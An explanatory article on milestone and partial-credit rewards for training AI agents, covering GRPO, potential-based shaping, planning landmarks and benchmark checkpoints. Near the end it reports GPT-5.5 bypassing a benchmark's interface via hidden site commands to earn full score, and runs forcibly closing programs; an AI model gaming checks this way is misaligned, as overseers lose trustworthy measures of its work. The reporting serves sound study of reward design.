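# Where the Milestones in Agent Rewards Come From, and What the Source Changes

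## Milestone rewards and who or what defines them

An AI agent receives a milestone reward during training for reaching a milestone, which is an intermediate state or event in a task, such as opening the right app on the way to deleting a file. An agent here is a model that acts in an environment over many steps, by clicking, typing or running commands. Tasks rarely come with milestones, so a person, a program or a body of data has to supply them. That supplier is the milestone source. Sources differ in cost and in how many valid ways of doing the task their milestones cover, so an agent may pick up different habits depending on the source.

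### Learning from the outcome alone

These agents learn by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a score. Each attempt at a task produces a trajectory, or run, which is the full record of what the agent observed and did. A reward rates the run, and the training algorithm then adjusts the policy, the agent's rule for choosing its next action, to make highly rated behaviour more likely. The simplest reward is an outcome reward, which is 1 if the agent completed the task and 0 if it did not. For a coding agent, it can be based on whether the project's tests pass.

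Agent runs are long, which makes it difficult to score them with a single number at the end. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of methods for dividing credit among an agent's actions, puts them at 10 to more than 100 turns, where a turn is one response from the model and one reply from the environment. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Every Rollout Fails*, measured an average of 83.7 turns on software tasks for a model with 9 billion parameters. Zhang points out that one wrong command at turn 3 gets the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, which introduces the BEACON method, describe correct early actions that lose credit because a later action ruined the run. A run that gets most of the way scores zero, the same as one that makes no progress.

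Many of the experiments on language agents use an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), or a close relative. GRPO samples a group of runs of the same task and gives each run an advantage, which is its reward compared with the group's:

advantage = (reward of this run − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

A positive advantage makes the actions in that run more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. GRPO compares each run with the others in its group, so it needs no separate model to estimate how promising a situation is. The comparison also means that when every run in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that group.

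If each run succeeds independently with probability *p*, a group of *n* runs is informative, meaning it contains both a success and a failure, with probability 1 − *p*ⁿ − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. *Explore More, Drift Less* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a task that the agent solves 5% of the time, where 34% of groups are informative with 8 runs and 81% with 32. Many training tasks are much harder. Hou and colleagues used 3,200 software tasks, and their 8-billion-parameter starting model solved about 0.5% of the 1,087 medium ones and 0.2% of the 1,771 hard ones. At a 0.5% success rate, the formula gives roughly 4% for groups of 8 and 15% for groups of 32. The same model solved 99% of the 342 easy tasks, where groups tend to be uninformative because nearly every run succeeds.

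When only one run succeeds in a rare informative group of *n*, that lucky run dominates the update. Its advantage is √(*n* − 1), or about 5.6 in a group of 32, compared with −0.18 for each failure. Training does not reliably fix the shortage of informative groups. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) reports that groups with identical rewards persisted throughout the training of a phone agent and tended to become more common as the policy became consistently right or consistently wrong on particular tasks.

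Milestones are one response to this, and sampling more runs is another. Pu and colleagues ran each of 90 tasks 32 times at every training step, using only an outcome reward. Their 14-billion-parameter model scored 86.9% on the standard test set of AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday app tasks that the agent performs by writing code, and led its public leaderboard in February 2026. Cutting the runs per task to 8 lowered the score by 16.4 points. Rewarding the fraction of tests passed, a form of partial credit, made the result 1.8 points worse. They trained each variant only once, so the smaller difference means little, but it doesn't support the idea that partial credit always helps.

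Model size may matter too. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-task agents, cites a study in which smaller models benefited from staged rewards while larger ones learned faster from simpler dense rewards. Most milestone experiments with language agents use small models, with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters, for which staged rewards look most useful.

### Three decisions inside one reward

Setting up a milestone reward involves three decisions: which points in a run count as milestones, how the training program detects that a run has reached one, and how much reward it then gives. The rule or model that detects milestones is called the detector. Papers usually present these decisions as a single method, which makes it easy to blame the list of milestones for a fault in the detector or the reward amount.

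ADMIRE, a training method for phone agents, shows that defining milestones and detecting them can be handled separately. In *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents*, Zheng, Mo and colleagues (2026) have a large language model, GPT-4o, reduce one of the agent's successful runs to a short list of written steps, which become the milestones. A small model then detects when the agent reaches them. It converts the description of the agent's current action and the next milestone into vectors, and counts a hit when their similarity exceeds 0.75. Only the next unreached milestone is eligible, so the agent has to follow the order of the list.

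In a failed run, every step receives a reward equal to the fraction of the milestone list that the run completed, and steps that hit a milestone receive a bonus. In a successful run, only steps that hit a milestone receive extra reward. The milestone reward starts with a weight of 0.3, compared with 1 for the outcome reward, and shrinks by 1% per training epoch.

Each of these could change without the others changing. On 500 hand-labelled pairs of milestones and actions, the vector detector was right 81.3% of the time. GPT-4o, used as a judge, was right 85.4% of the time but took 780 seconds, compared with 11 for the vector detector. The vector detector was therefore wrong on almost a fifth of the pairs, regardless of the quality of the milestones, although the fixed order should prevent some errors in practice.

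The rules for assigning rewards vary just as widely. BEACON, the method of Wang and colleagues, rewards every action that leads up to a milestone and discounts the reward by 5% for each step of distance, so an action ten steps before the milestone receives about 60% of the full amount. Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026) present MiRA, a web agent from Google DeepMind, in *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. They train a separate network to predict how far along a run is and reward increases in that prediction, so the agent receives some signal at every step, including between milestones.

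A detector can also fail when the list of milestones is correct. *MAPLE* (2026), a paper on phone agents, warns that programmed checks of a phone's internal state sometimes reject a task that the agent completed by a valid alternative workflow. Those checks are on the final outcome, but a milestone check of the same kind would have the same weakness, and rewriting the list would not fix it.

### Five sources

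**Human annotators** who know the task write down its milestones. They can recognize when two different screens represent the same progress, which is hard to program. But each new task takes more of their time, and their milestones are usually static, meaning they are set before training and don't change during it. Zheng and colleagues compared ADMIRE with lists like these, and gave the annotators the same instructions as the language model.

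A language model can define the milestones by planning the task. For MiRA, Wang and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the task description, the current state of the website and two worked examples for each category of site, and asked it for subgoals. Generating subgoals for a new task then takes a few model calls. The planner may be wrong about how the site works, and even sensible subgoals can be too narrow, since the trained agent occasionally succeeded without reaching some of them.

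**Expert demonstrations.** A program records a competent person performing the task, and a rule or a model then picks milestones out of the recording. These milestones are known to be reachable because the person reached them, but each recording shows only one route. *AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie et al., 2024), which presents a benchmark of 116 phone tasks, objects to grading agents step by step against recorded human runs, because an agent can take several paths to the same goal and can recover from its mistakes along the way. The objection is about evaluation, but it seems stronger for training, where the comparison also shapes what the agent does next.

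Some milestones are changes in the environment's state, which the software already tracks. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, BEACON's detector registers events such as picking up an object or finishing heating it. In WebShop, a simulated online store, it detects page transitions that lead towards the product. ScienceWorld, a simulated laboratory, provides its own subgoal signals. Wang and colleagues stress that this approach needs no manual annotation or learned model. Someone still has to choose which changes count, but they choose for a whole environment rather than for each task.

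**The agent itself** can supply milestones through its successful runs, and ADMIRE extracts them with a language model. *MileGPO* (2026) describes a way to infer them from groups of the agent's own runs and their final rewards, without annotation or an extra model. Such milestones can be adaptive, meaning the training program revises them as the agent finds new ways to succeed. But tasks nobody has solved yet, where help is most needed, provide no successful runs to learn from. Self-set goals avoid this problem because the agent picks a state it cannot yet reach reliably and earns a reward for reaching it, whether or not the task requires that state.

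Real systems often mix these sources. ADMIRE needs a language model to write its list, but the route comes from the agent's own run, so its milestones count as the agent's own. *MIRA* (Nourzad and Joe-Wong, 2026), which is unrelated to Google DeepMind's MiRA, stores subgoals from a language model alongside the best segments of the agent's runs. It reduces the store's influence on training as the policy improves.

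### Deleting a note

One AndroidWorld task is to delete a note with a given name in Markor, a note-taking app. The agent has ten steps, and a program checks the phone's file system to see whether the note is gone. The agent can scroll through the notes until the right one appears, or tap the search button and type the name. Either way, it then selects the note, taps delete and confirms. It could also delete the file from the phone's file manager, which would presumably also pass the check.

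The lists below are invented, but each is the kind of list that its source would plausibly give.

| Source | Plausible milestones | What the list leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | Markor open; note in view; delete dialog open; deletion confirmed | The file manager |
| Language model planner | Markor open; note in view; note's menu open; "Delete" chosen; deletion confirmed | The file manager, and any version of Markor without such a menu |
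| Demonstration by an expert who scrolled | Markor open; notes scrolled to the right one; delete dialog open; deletion confirmed | Search and the file manager |
| State changes in the environment | Markor in the foreground; file gone | Everything between opening the app and finishing |
| Agent's own runs | After a first success by scrolling: the same as the demonstration. After a later success by search: Markor open; search box open; name typed; delete dialog open; deletion confirmed | Search at first, then scrolling; the file manager throughout |

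The annotated route is the way of completing the task that a milestone list describes. For the demonstration list, it is scrolling. Route coverage is the share of valid routes that a list's milestones match. The human annotator's wording, "note in view", raises coverage because it fits both scrolling and search. If the three routes are the only valid ones, the human list covers two of them and the demonstration list covers one. A list of only landmarks, which are facts that must hold at some point in every valid solution, would cover all three.

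The agent's own list also covers only one route at a time. ADMIRE instructs the language model to revise the milestones when a new run shows a more minimal or effective way to complete the task. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a search shortcut that replaces scrolling. An update can thus replace the listed route with a better one, but it doesn't increase the number of routes the list covers.

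Task coverage is the share of training tasks, and of stages within them, that have usable milestones. The environment's list has poor coverage because deleting a note changes the file system only once, at the end, and that change is the outcome itself. The agent's own list has no coverage until the first success, though in ADMIRE 92.7% of tasks had milestones by the end of training.

Each source of milestones requires different resources, which may be annotators' hours, model calls, recordings by experts, programming, or the failed runs that come before a first success. Programmed checks also need work after they are written. Six volunteers who examined the AndroidWorld tasks for Rawles and colleagues found more than 30 bugs.

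To see how these properties affect the policy, suppose GRPO samples four runs that all fail. Two scroll to the note, open the delete dialog and run out of steps. A third finds the note by searching and also gets as far as the delete dialog. The fourth opens the wrong app. An outcome reward gives all four zero, so the policy learns nothing from them.

If each run's reward is instead the fraction of the demonstration list it completed, and the detector counts items only in order, the two scrolling runs get 0.75 each and the wrong-app run gets 0. The searching run gets only 0.25 because it never scrolls to the note, so the detector doesn't count any later items. The advantages are about +0.96 for each scrolling run, −0.58 for the searching run and −1.35 for the wrong-app run. Training would make searching less likely, although it brought the agent exactly as close to the goal as scrolling did.

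Two small changes alter that result. If the detector accepts milestones in any order, the searching run earns 0.5 and its advantage is zero. If the detector keeps the order but the second milestone reads "note in view", the searching run earns 0.75 and its advantage is +0.58. Halving every milestone reward would not change these advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the change. The size of the milestone rewards matters once a run in the group succeeds, because the advantages then depend on how large those rewards are relative to the reward for finishing.

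## Theory: when a milestone reward leaves every valid route open

In the note example, training discouraged searching because it compared failed runs with each other. A milestone reward can also do damage when every run succeeds, by changing which route earns the most. Potential-based shaping, from reinforcement learning theory, is a general way to prevent this. Automated planning theory also suggests a way, which is to reward only the points that every valid route must pass through.

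### How a small bonus changes the best route

Suppose a task has two valid routes. Route A takes 10 steps and passes three annotated milestones, at steps 3, 6 and 9. Route B takes 6 steps and passes none of them. Finishing earns a reward of 1 either way. Training uses a discount of 0.95, meaning that a reward at step *t* counts for 0.95ᵗ of its face value, so the shorter route is worth more:

value of A = 0.95¹⁰ = 0.599
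value of B = 0.95⁶ = 0.735

If each milestone now adds a bonus *b* once per run, route A gains *b* × (0.95³ + 0.95⁶ + 0.95⁹), or about 2.22*b*, and route B gains nothing. With a bonus of 0.1, A rises to 0.821 and becomes the better route. A overtakes B when the bonus exceeds about 0.061, the point where A's extra reward equals the original gap of 0.136.

Three bonuses of 0.061 add up to less than a fifth of the reward for finishing. Keeping milestone rewards small compared with the outcome reward is therefore not enough by itself, because their effect depends on the gap in value between the valid routes, which may be tiny. Without a discount, both routes are worth 1, so a bonus of any size makes A the better one.

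GRPO makes the undiscounted case more extreme. In a group of four successful runs, two by each route, an outcome reward alone gives every run an advantage of zero, so the policy doesn't change. With a bonus of 0.1 per milestone, the A runs earn 1.3 and the B runs earn 1, which gives advantages of +1 and −1. A bonus of 0.001 gives the same advantages, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. With either bonus, training would push the agent away from route B, even though it works every time.

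Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* that one-time milestone bonuses stop an agent from accumulating reward through repetition, such as circling to collect the same bonus, but can still change which run the agent prefers.

### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards leave the best policy alone. Their method attaches a score to every state, called its potential and written Φ. When the agent moves from state *s* to state *s′*, it receives an extra reward equal to the discounted change in potential, where γ is the discount:

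F(*s*, *s′*) = γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)

An agent thus gains reward when it moves to a state with a higher potential and loses reward when it moves to one with a lower potential. The potential can be any function of the state. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of added reward can make a bad policy look best in some task, unless the designer knows more about the task.

To see why the method works, add up the shaping rewards along one run. Each state the run passes through contributes twice. Arriving there at step *t* contributes γᵗ × γΦ, and leaving at the next step contributes −γᵗ⁺¹ × Φ, so the two cancel. Only the ends of the run survive. For a run of *N* steps, the total is:

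γ × [γᴺΦ(final state) − Φ(starting state)]

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) derives the same result without the leading γ because it leaves the first step undiscounted. All runs of a task from the same starting state have the same starting term, so if the final state has potential zero, they all receive the same total shaping reward, whatever route they take.

Milestones fit this scheme if the potential is 0.1 times the number of milestones reached so far, and zero once the run ends. The shaping rewards on route A are as follows.

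| Step on route A | Potential afterwards | Shaping reward | Discounted total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 (first milestone) | 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.081 |
| 4–5 | 0.1 | −0.005 each | 0.074 |
| 6 (second milestone) | 0.2 | 0.090 | 0.140 |
| 7–8 | 0.2 | −0.010 each | 0.126 |
| 9 (third milestone) | 0.3 | 0.085 | 0.180 |
| 10 (finish) | 0 | −0.300 | 0 |

On route A, the agent gains about 0.18 in milestone reward along the way and loses all of it at the finish. On route B, the potential is zero throughout, so the milestone reward adds nothing. Route A is still worth 0.599 and route B 0.735.

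Leaving out the repayment breaks the guarantee. If the final state on route A keeps its potential of 0.3, A gains 0.171 and totals 0.769, more than B. Grześ gives a more extreme example with two possible endings, one with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The agent should choose the second, but shaping makes it prefer the first at any discount factor above 10/99, or about 0.10. To fix this, Grześ sets the potential to zero wherever a run stops, including when it runs out of steps. The same state can keep its usual potential in runs that continue past it.

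The potential must also be a function of the state, so the state must record which milestones the run has reached. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of slides on the work of Ng and colleagues, describes one of their experiments, in which an agent must collect four numbered flags in order and then reach a goal. Ng and colleagues added the flags collected so far to the state. Their potential was an estimate of the remaining cost, which shrank as the agent collected flags.

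Klassen also outlines the proof for tasks where chance affects what happens. Let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the expected future reward for taking action *a* in state *s* and acting as well as possible afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which sets it equal to the expected next reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Subtracting Φ(*s*) from both sides, then adding and subtracting γΦ(*s′*) on the right, gives the Bellman equation for the shaped task, with *Q*(*s*, *a*) − Φ(*s*) as its solution. Every action in a state loses the same amount, so the best action doesn't change. A similar identity holds for every policy, so a nearly optimal policy for the shaped task is also nearly optimal for the original one.

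### What strict shaping costs under GRPO

GRPO samples all the runs in a group from the same starting point. If it scores each run by its total reward, strict shaping adds the same constant to every score, and subtracting the group's mean removes the constant. The milestones then have no effect on training. A group in which every run fails still provides no training signal, which is the problem milestones were meant to solve.

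Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *TEV*, drop the guarantee for this reason. They generate long computing tasks, such as rebuilding a damaged sales database, from a hidden specification of the correct result at each stage. A scoring program compares the agent's files with that specification and computes a potential between 0 and 1. They keep the final potential instead of setting it to zero, so a run's total reward is:

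1 if the run passes + 0.25 × Φ(final state)

They tested the signal on 24 groups of eight runs of the database task. All 192 runs failed, but the potential differed within every group.

A passing run earns 1.25 and a failing run at most 0.25, so no failing run can outscore a passing one. The reward depends only on the final files, so two runs that produce the same files by different methods earn the same reward. Among failing runs, however, the reward may favor some routes over others. If two runs both ran out of time, one that keeps correct work in scratch files and writes the outputs last would presumably score below one that writes each output as it goes.

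The reward can also change how whole policies rank. Suppose one policy never finishes but always comes close, earning about 0.25 on average. A second finishes 15% of the time and otherwise produces nothing, for an average of 0.19. The first policy ranks higher even though it never succeeds. Hu and colleagues show that such a reversal can happen only when the success rates differ by less than 20 percentage points. This bound is useful for a strong agent, but on the hardest tasks early in training, most differences are smaller than 20 points.

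Other milestone methods also depart from strict shaping. Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe MiRA's approach as pragmatic shaping, and *MileGPO* discards negative changes in potential.

### Landmarks, the milestones that every route shares

Another way to treat valid routes equally is to reward only landmarks, the facts that hold at some point in every valid solution. The concept comes from automated planning, where a program searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. *Ordered Landmarks in Planning* (Hoffmann, Porteous and Sebastia, 2004) illustrates it with toy blocks. Block D sits on block C, and the goal requires C to be on top of block A. Every solution must first take D off C, so "C is clear" is a landmark. Facts that are true at the start or required by the goal are trivially landmarks too.

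If each landmark carries a one-time bonus, with no discount, and the bonuses add up to *B*, then every successful run earns exactly 1 + *B*, because it reaches every landmark. A failed run earns at most *B*. So if some policy can succeed every time, the best policies under this reward are exactly the ones that always succeed, by whichever route. If an optional milestone, one that lies on only some routes, also carries a bonus *b*, successful runs on those routes earn 1 + *B* + *b* and the others still earn 1 + *B*, so the reward favours the routes that include it.

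Landmark bonuses also provide the learning signal that strict shaping loses under GRPO. Failed runs differ in how many landmarks they reach, so a group in which every run fails can still have nonzero advantages. If every run succeeds, the advantages are all zero, even when the runs take different routes.

The equality holds only without a discount and only among completed runs. With a discount, an early landmark adds more reward than a late one. Suppose a 10-step route reaches a landmark at step 2, while a 9-step route reaches it at step 8. With the 0.95 discount, a landmark bonus above about 0.13 gives the longer route the higher return. Among failed runs, a route with early landmarks scores higher than one with late landmarks, even if both runs stopped equally close to the goal. And if even the best policy sometimes fails, a less successful policy can get a higher average return by collecting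 more landmarks in its failures, as in the reward of Hu and colleagues.

The order of milestones also matters, because some detectors, including ADMIRE's, count them only in a fixed sequence. Hoffmann and colleagues distinguish necessary orders, which every solution obeys, from reasonable orders, which usually save effort because achieving the second fact first would mean undoing it later. Solutions don't have to follow reasonable orders, and in the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, forcing a planner to follow them can rule out every solution. A detector with a fixed order therefore treats successful runs equally only if they all reach the landmarks in that order.

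Landmarks may also be scarce. In the note example, if deleting the file from the file manager counts as valid, neither "Markor open" nor any step inside Markor is a landmark, and little remains except the goal itself. Each additional valid route can remove landmarks but never adds any, so flexible tasks, where an annotated route is most restrictive, tend to offer the fewest safe milestones. One way around this is a disjunctive landmark. *Revisiting Landmarks* (Hanou, Dumančić and de Weerdt, 2025) gives the example of a delivery truck that must pass through either cell 2 or cell 3. The equivalent for the note would be "found in Markor or in the file manager", with a single bonus for either, but whoever writes that milestone has to know about both routes.

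### What example runs can show

A single successful run is not enough to identify which of its states are landmarks. Everything that happened in the run could have been necessary, because the run contains no example of success without it. If the expert in the demonstration scrolled to the note, the recording shows that scrolling works, but not whether anything else does.

A second successful run can rule out candidates by succeeding without them. For example, a run that finds the note by searching shows that scrolling is optional. "Markor open" remains a candidate until someone supplies a successful run that uses the file manager instead. Failed runs can't rule out candidates, because a failed run may well have missed a landmark.

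This helps only if the runs differ. Suppose 10% of an agent's successful runs avoid a certain milestone. The chance that five independent successful runs all pass through it is 0.9⁵, or 59%, and it takes 29 runs to bring that chance below 5%. But if an expert always scrolls, even a thousand recordings of that expert will leave scrolling on the list. The agent's own runs have the same problem once training has made its behavior less varied.

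Hanou and colleagues learn landmarks from solved examples, so they define a landmark as something that holds in every run supplied, which is a weaker condition than holding in every possible solution. In *Induction of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning*, Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues (2019) describe a program that learns a diagram of subgoals from the agent's runs during training, and learns a new one whenever a run doesn't fit the current diagram. In simple grid worlds, this worked about as well as giving the agent a correct diagram in advance. However, the agent still has to come across an alternative route before the diagram can include it.

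Proving that a fact is a landmark requires a model of the task. Hoffmann and colleagues use a formal description that lists what each action requires, what it makes true and what it makes false. Even then, deciding whether a fact is a landmark is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. They therefore use a faster test. They delete every action that could make the fact true, assume that the remaining actions never undo anything, and check whether the goal is still reachable. If it isn't, the fact is a landmark. The test can miss landmarks, but every fact it identifies is one.

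Their road-map example shows why the test is needed. A traveller can go from city A to city D through city E, or by a longer road through B and C. Their program first looks for candidates among the earliest ways to reach the goal, so it proposes E. It then deletes the moves into E, finds that the traveller can still reach D by the longer road, and discards E. A milestone list based on the most efficient demonstration would also wrongly include E, but there would be no test to remove it.

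Where a suitable model exists, its landmarks can serve as training subgoals. *Leveraging Approximate Symbolic Models for Reinforcement Learning via Skill Diversity* (2022) takes this approach, on the grounds that a fact true in all plans must also be true in the plan the agent needs. Phones and websites rarely come with a formal description of every action, but a human annotator or a language model can still propose milestones they judge necessary. A single successful run that skips a proposed milestone shows that the judgment was wrong.

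### Why a harmless potential can still steer the agent

Potential-based shaping is guaranteed not to change which policy is best, but a real agent trains for a limited time and may never find that policy. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows how shaping affects Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps an estimate of *Q* for every state and action. An agent with shaping rewards learns exactly as it would without them if its initial estimates for each state were higher by that state's potential, Φ. The potential therefore works as a first guess about how promising each state is, and it influences where the agent explores until the agent has enough experience to correct it.

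A bad guess can make learning much slower. Wiewiora notes that when the initial estimates are too low, an agent may need time exponential in the number of states and actions just to find the goal. Klassen observes that the ideal potential is the true value of each state, which would make learning easy. In the two-route example, the milestone potential reaches 0.3 on route A and stays at zero on route B, although B is the better route. The agent also collects its 0.18 on A before losing it at the final step. An agent that mostly follows its current estimates may settle on A and rarely try B.

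Koprulu, Li and colleagues (2024) use this effect on purpose in *Dense Dynamics-Aware Reward Synthesis*. They build a potential from a few expert demonstrations. The potential is high in states from which the agent can quickly join a demonstration and follow it to the goal. The best policy stays the same, but the shaped reward draws the agent towards the demonstrated routes while data are scarce. They strengthen this pull early in training by starting the agent's discount factor at zero, so that the agent moves wherever the potential rises. They then raise the discount factor to its normal value, because an agent that kept following the potential would only become as good as the demonstrations.

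## Records of annotation work: what human checkpoints cover and cost

Most documented work on human-written milestones comes from agent benchmarks. Their designers break long tasks into intermediate checks, usually called checkpoints or subtasks, to give agents partial credit. A checkpoint is in effect a milestone with its own detector, but benchmarks use checkpoints to grade agents rather than train them.

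### How annotators write and test a checkpoint

*OSWORLD 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) includes a detailed record of the annotation work behind its benchmark of 108 computer tasks. In one task, the agent files an expense claim using receipts from an inbox, charges from a bank account and codes from a policy document. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours.

For about 90% of the tasks, a trained annotator learned the software by reading tutorials and manuals and experimenting with it. The annotator then drafted the instruction, the input files and the final state that a correct run should produce, and a second annotator checked the draft for ambiguous scoring criteria. Yuan and colleagues also asked a language model for task ideas, but its designs tended to leave out other valid solutions.

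The annotator next builds the environment and writes the scoring program. The benchmark runs its own copies of services such as email and banking, which store their state as structured data. When a run ends, the program checks that data and the agent's files against the checkpoints. In one task, the agent must black out every spider in a video game clip. The program samples moments of the edited clip, gives no credit where the box misses the spider, and deducts credit where a box hides too much background. An agent that put one box on the wrong side of the frame and made others too large scored 0.69 out of 1.

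A language model answers yes-or-no questions about properties of the result that are hard to check with code, such as whether an email suits its context. These answers determine 11.53% of the total score and at most half of the score on any task. The model that Yuan and colleagues chose as the judge agreed with human labels on 98.5% of checkpoints, measured on states taken from 20 tasks.

In the final stage, a coding agent writes unit tests for the scoring program, and two people complete the task to see whether the checkpoints cover the main workflow. Several strong AI agents then attempt it, and their runs sometimes reveal solutions that the annotator had not foreseen. The annotators also look for checks that are too loose or too strict. For example, a program that checks only the waypoints gives credit for a driving route when the task asks for the shortest walking route, and one that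 is too strict about formatting denies credit for a correct answer. If the valid answers form a limited set, the annotators loosen the check. Otherwise they tighten the instruction or drop the task.

Loosening a check raises route coverage, but tightening the instruction only makes some alternative routes invalid. Dropping awkward tasks also makes task coverage look better, since it is part of the reason every remaining task has checkpoints. Checkpoints cover the stages of the remaining tasks densely, averaging 27.25 per task, or about one for every 12 steps that Claude Opus 4.7 took.

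Even this much testing leaves errors. In a visa application task, Claude Opus 4.7 lost points because the scoring program mishandled an equivalent form of an answer. Yuan and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to label the runs of four models, and people verified the labels. Depending on the model, 31% to 43% of runs showed a plausible mismatch between the visible or intended state and what the environment or scoring program recorded. These percentages are not an error rate for the checkpoints, because the label also covers expired sessions and environment resets. However, all of these faults would carry over into a training program.

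### Weighted subtasks

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, used similar methods for 46 tasks that an agent performs by typing commands, such as repairing a program that analyses climate data. After the run, a grading program gives each subtask *k* a score *r*ₖ between 0 and 1 and combines the scores using weights *w*ₖ:

*R* = (*w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*r*ₖ) ÷ (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₖ)

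The weights are equal by default, with more on the final goal where a task needs it. Some subtasks are pass or fail, while others give partial credit, for instance according to how close a reproduced figure comes to the original. If an agent scores 1, 1, 0.5 and 0 on four subtasks, the last of which is the final goal, it earns 0.625 with equal weights and 0.5 if the final goal counts double. The formula ignores the order in which the agent did the work.

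Each task has a reference solution that must earn full marks on hidden test cases. The hidden cases change details such as field names and missing values, so an agent can't pass by memorising the visible examples. Li and colleagues generated 120 candidate tasks and kept 46. They ran 17 models on each task, giving 782 runs. Only 50 scored at least 0.95, while 491 scored between 0.05 and 0.95. Partial scores like these could supply the differences between failed runs that GRPO needs.

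A high checkpoint score is still a poor predictor of whether agents finish a task. In *AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), five annotators wrote 100 tasks for teams of 3 to 20 agents in an online role-playing game. For each task, they defined the agents' roles, set a goal with intermediate checkpoints and wrote a Python program to verify success. They piloted every task with two language models and revised it until only the agents' own mistakes caused failures. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini achieved almost the same share of checkpoints, 62.7% and 62.6%, but Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 45% of the tasks and GPT-5 Mini 36%. A training reward based only on the checkpoint score would barely distinguish the two.

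### Ordered and order-free checkpoints

Yuan and colleagues test the final state against all the checkpoints, in no fixed order, to allow different solution paths. In the expense task, an agent can read the bank record before or after the receipts and earn the same score for the finished claim.

Cao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Grana*, take the opposite approach with robots. They train a model that watches a robot and estimates how much of its task is complete. The user supplies an ordered list of *K* subtasks. The model picks out the unfinished subtask and estimates its progress, *p*, on a scale from 0 to 1:

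progress on the whole task = (number of earlier subtasks + *p*) ÷ *K*

When a robot assembling a toy aeroplane has finished six of nine subtasks and half of the seventh, its progress is 6.5/9. If it drops the screw it was inserting, its progress falls back to 6/9. Its progress does not increase if it reaches for the drill before the screw is in.

The two approaches can give very different scores. If a robot completes eight of nine independent subtasks but skips the third, an order-free count gives 8/9, while the ordered formula gives 2/9 because it treats the third subtask as the current one. Cao and colleagues note that the user can supply a different valid order for the same task, but each list still describes only one order. This limitation matters little when physics dictates the order, as it often does in assembly, but it matters more in office work, where many steps are independent.

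Order-free scoring and final-state scoring are usually used together, but they are separate choices. A detector could monitor the whole run and still accept milestones in any order. A final-state check covers only what remains after the run, so it misses any step that leaves no lasting trace. In the expense task, for example, the instruction mentions checking the charges against the bank account. An agent that copied the right amounts without looking at the account would presumably produce the same claim.

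Because of the same blind spot, agents can also earn credit through unintended routes. One task in *OSWORLD 2.0* asks the agent to select a hotel room while a moving pop-up gets in the way. GPT-5.5 read the website's code, found hidden commands, used them to open the checkout page directly, and received a full score. Yuan and colleagues classify this as unsafe. Across 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, about a third bypassed the visible interface in some way, including by forcibly closing programs.

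If a training program rewarded the hotel checkpoints, GRPO would give the same advantage to a run that used the hidden commands as to one that clicked through the site. But clicks often miss the moving pop-up, so the hidden commands would probably succeed more often, and training would reinforce them. An ordered list that required each visible step would prevent this, but it would also reject harmless shortcuts.

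Final-state checks also give no credit for work that the agent later undoes. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up benchmark, graded each run every 30 minutes. Sixty-five runs ended more than 0.05 below their score at 30 or 60 minutes, mostly in games and puzzles, where a later move can spoil the position. Withholding the credit makes sense if the agent has lost the progress for good, but a training program can't identify the sound earlier actions from a single final score.

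Someone who has only the last screenshot knows even less. *AGENTHORIZON* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) tested AI judges on recordings of people using computers. It paired some recordings with the instruction for a closely related task, so the work looked complete but broke a requirement. A judge given only the instruction and the final screenshot had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) of 49.1%, where guessing gives 50%. Final-state checks should do better, because a program that reads files and databases has much more information than a screenshot provides.

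### What the hours paid for

The available cost figures are all for related kinds of work, not for producing a set of training milestones. The table lists what each figure leaves out.

| Source | Time | Labour measured | Still needed for training milestones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lù and colleagues | 4 hours per recording | Designing pairs of related tasks and recording a run of each | Milestones and detectors |
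| Lù and colleagues | 7.15 hours per recording | The same, plus three rounds of review | Milestones and detectors |
| Cao and colleagues | 2.6 minutes per minute of video | Giving numerical progress scores to a robot recording | A detector for new runs |
| Cao and colleagues | 1.5 minutes per minute of video | Marking where subtasks end and where the robot performed badly | The subtask list and a detector for new runs |
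| Cao and colleagues | 1.1 minutes per minute of video | Marking only where subtasks end | The subtask list and a detector for new runs |

Annotating the 850 recordings in AgentHorizon took 3,400 hours, and reviews brought the total to 6,077.5. The original estimate was 1,960 hours, and Lù and colleagues attribute the overrun to extra review passes. The recordings average about 12 minutes and total 166 hours, only 5% of the annotation time. Most of the rest presumably went to designing the tasks, preparing the files and repeating failed attempts. Reviewers still had unresolved doubts about 327 recordings, which Lù and colleagues did not use as examples of success. Professional demonstrations therefore need checking before anyone extracts milestones from them.

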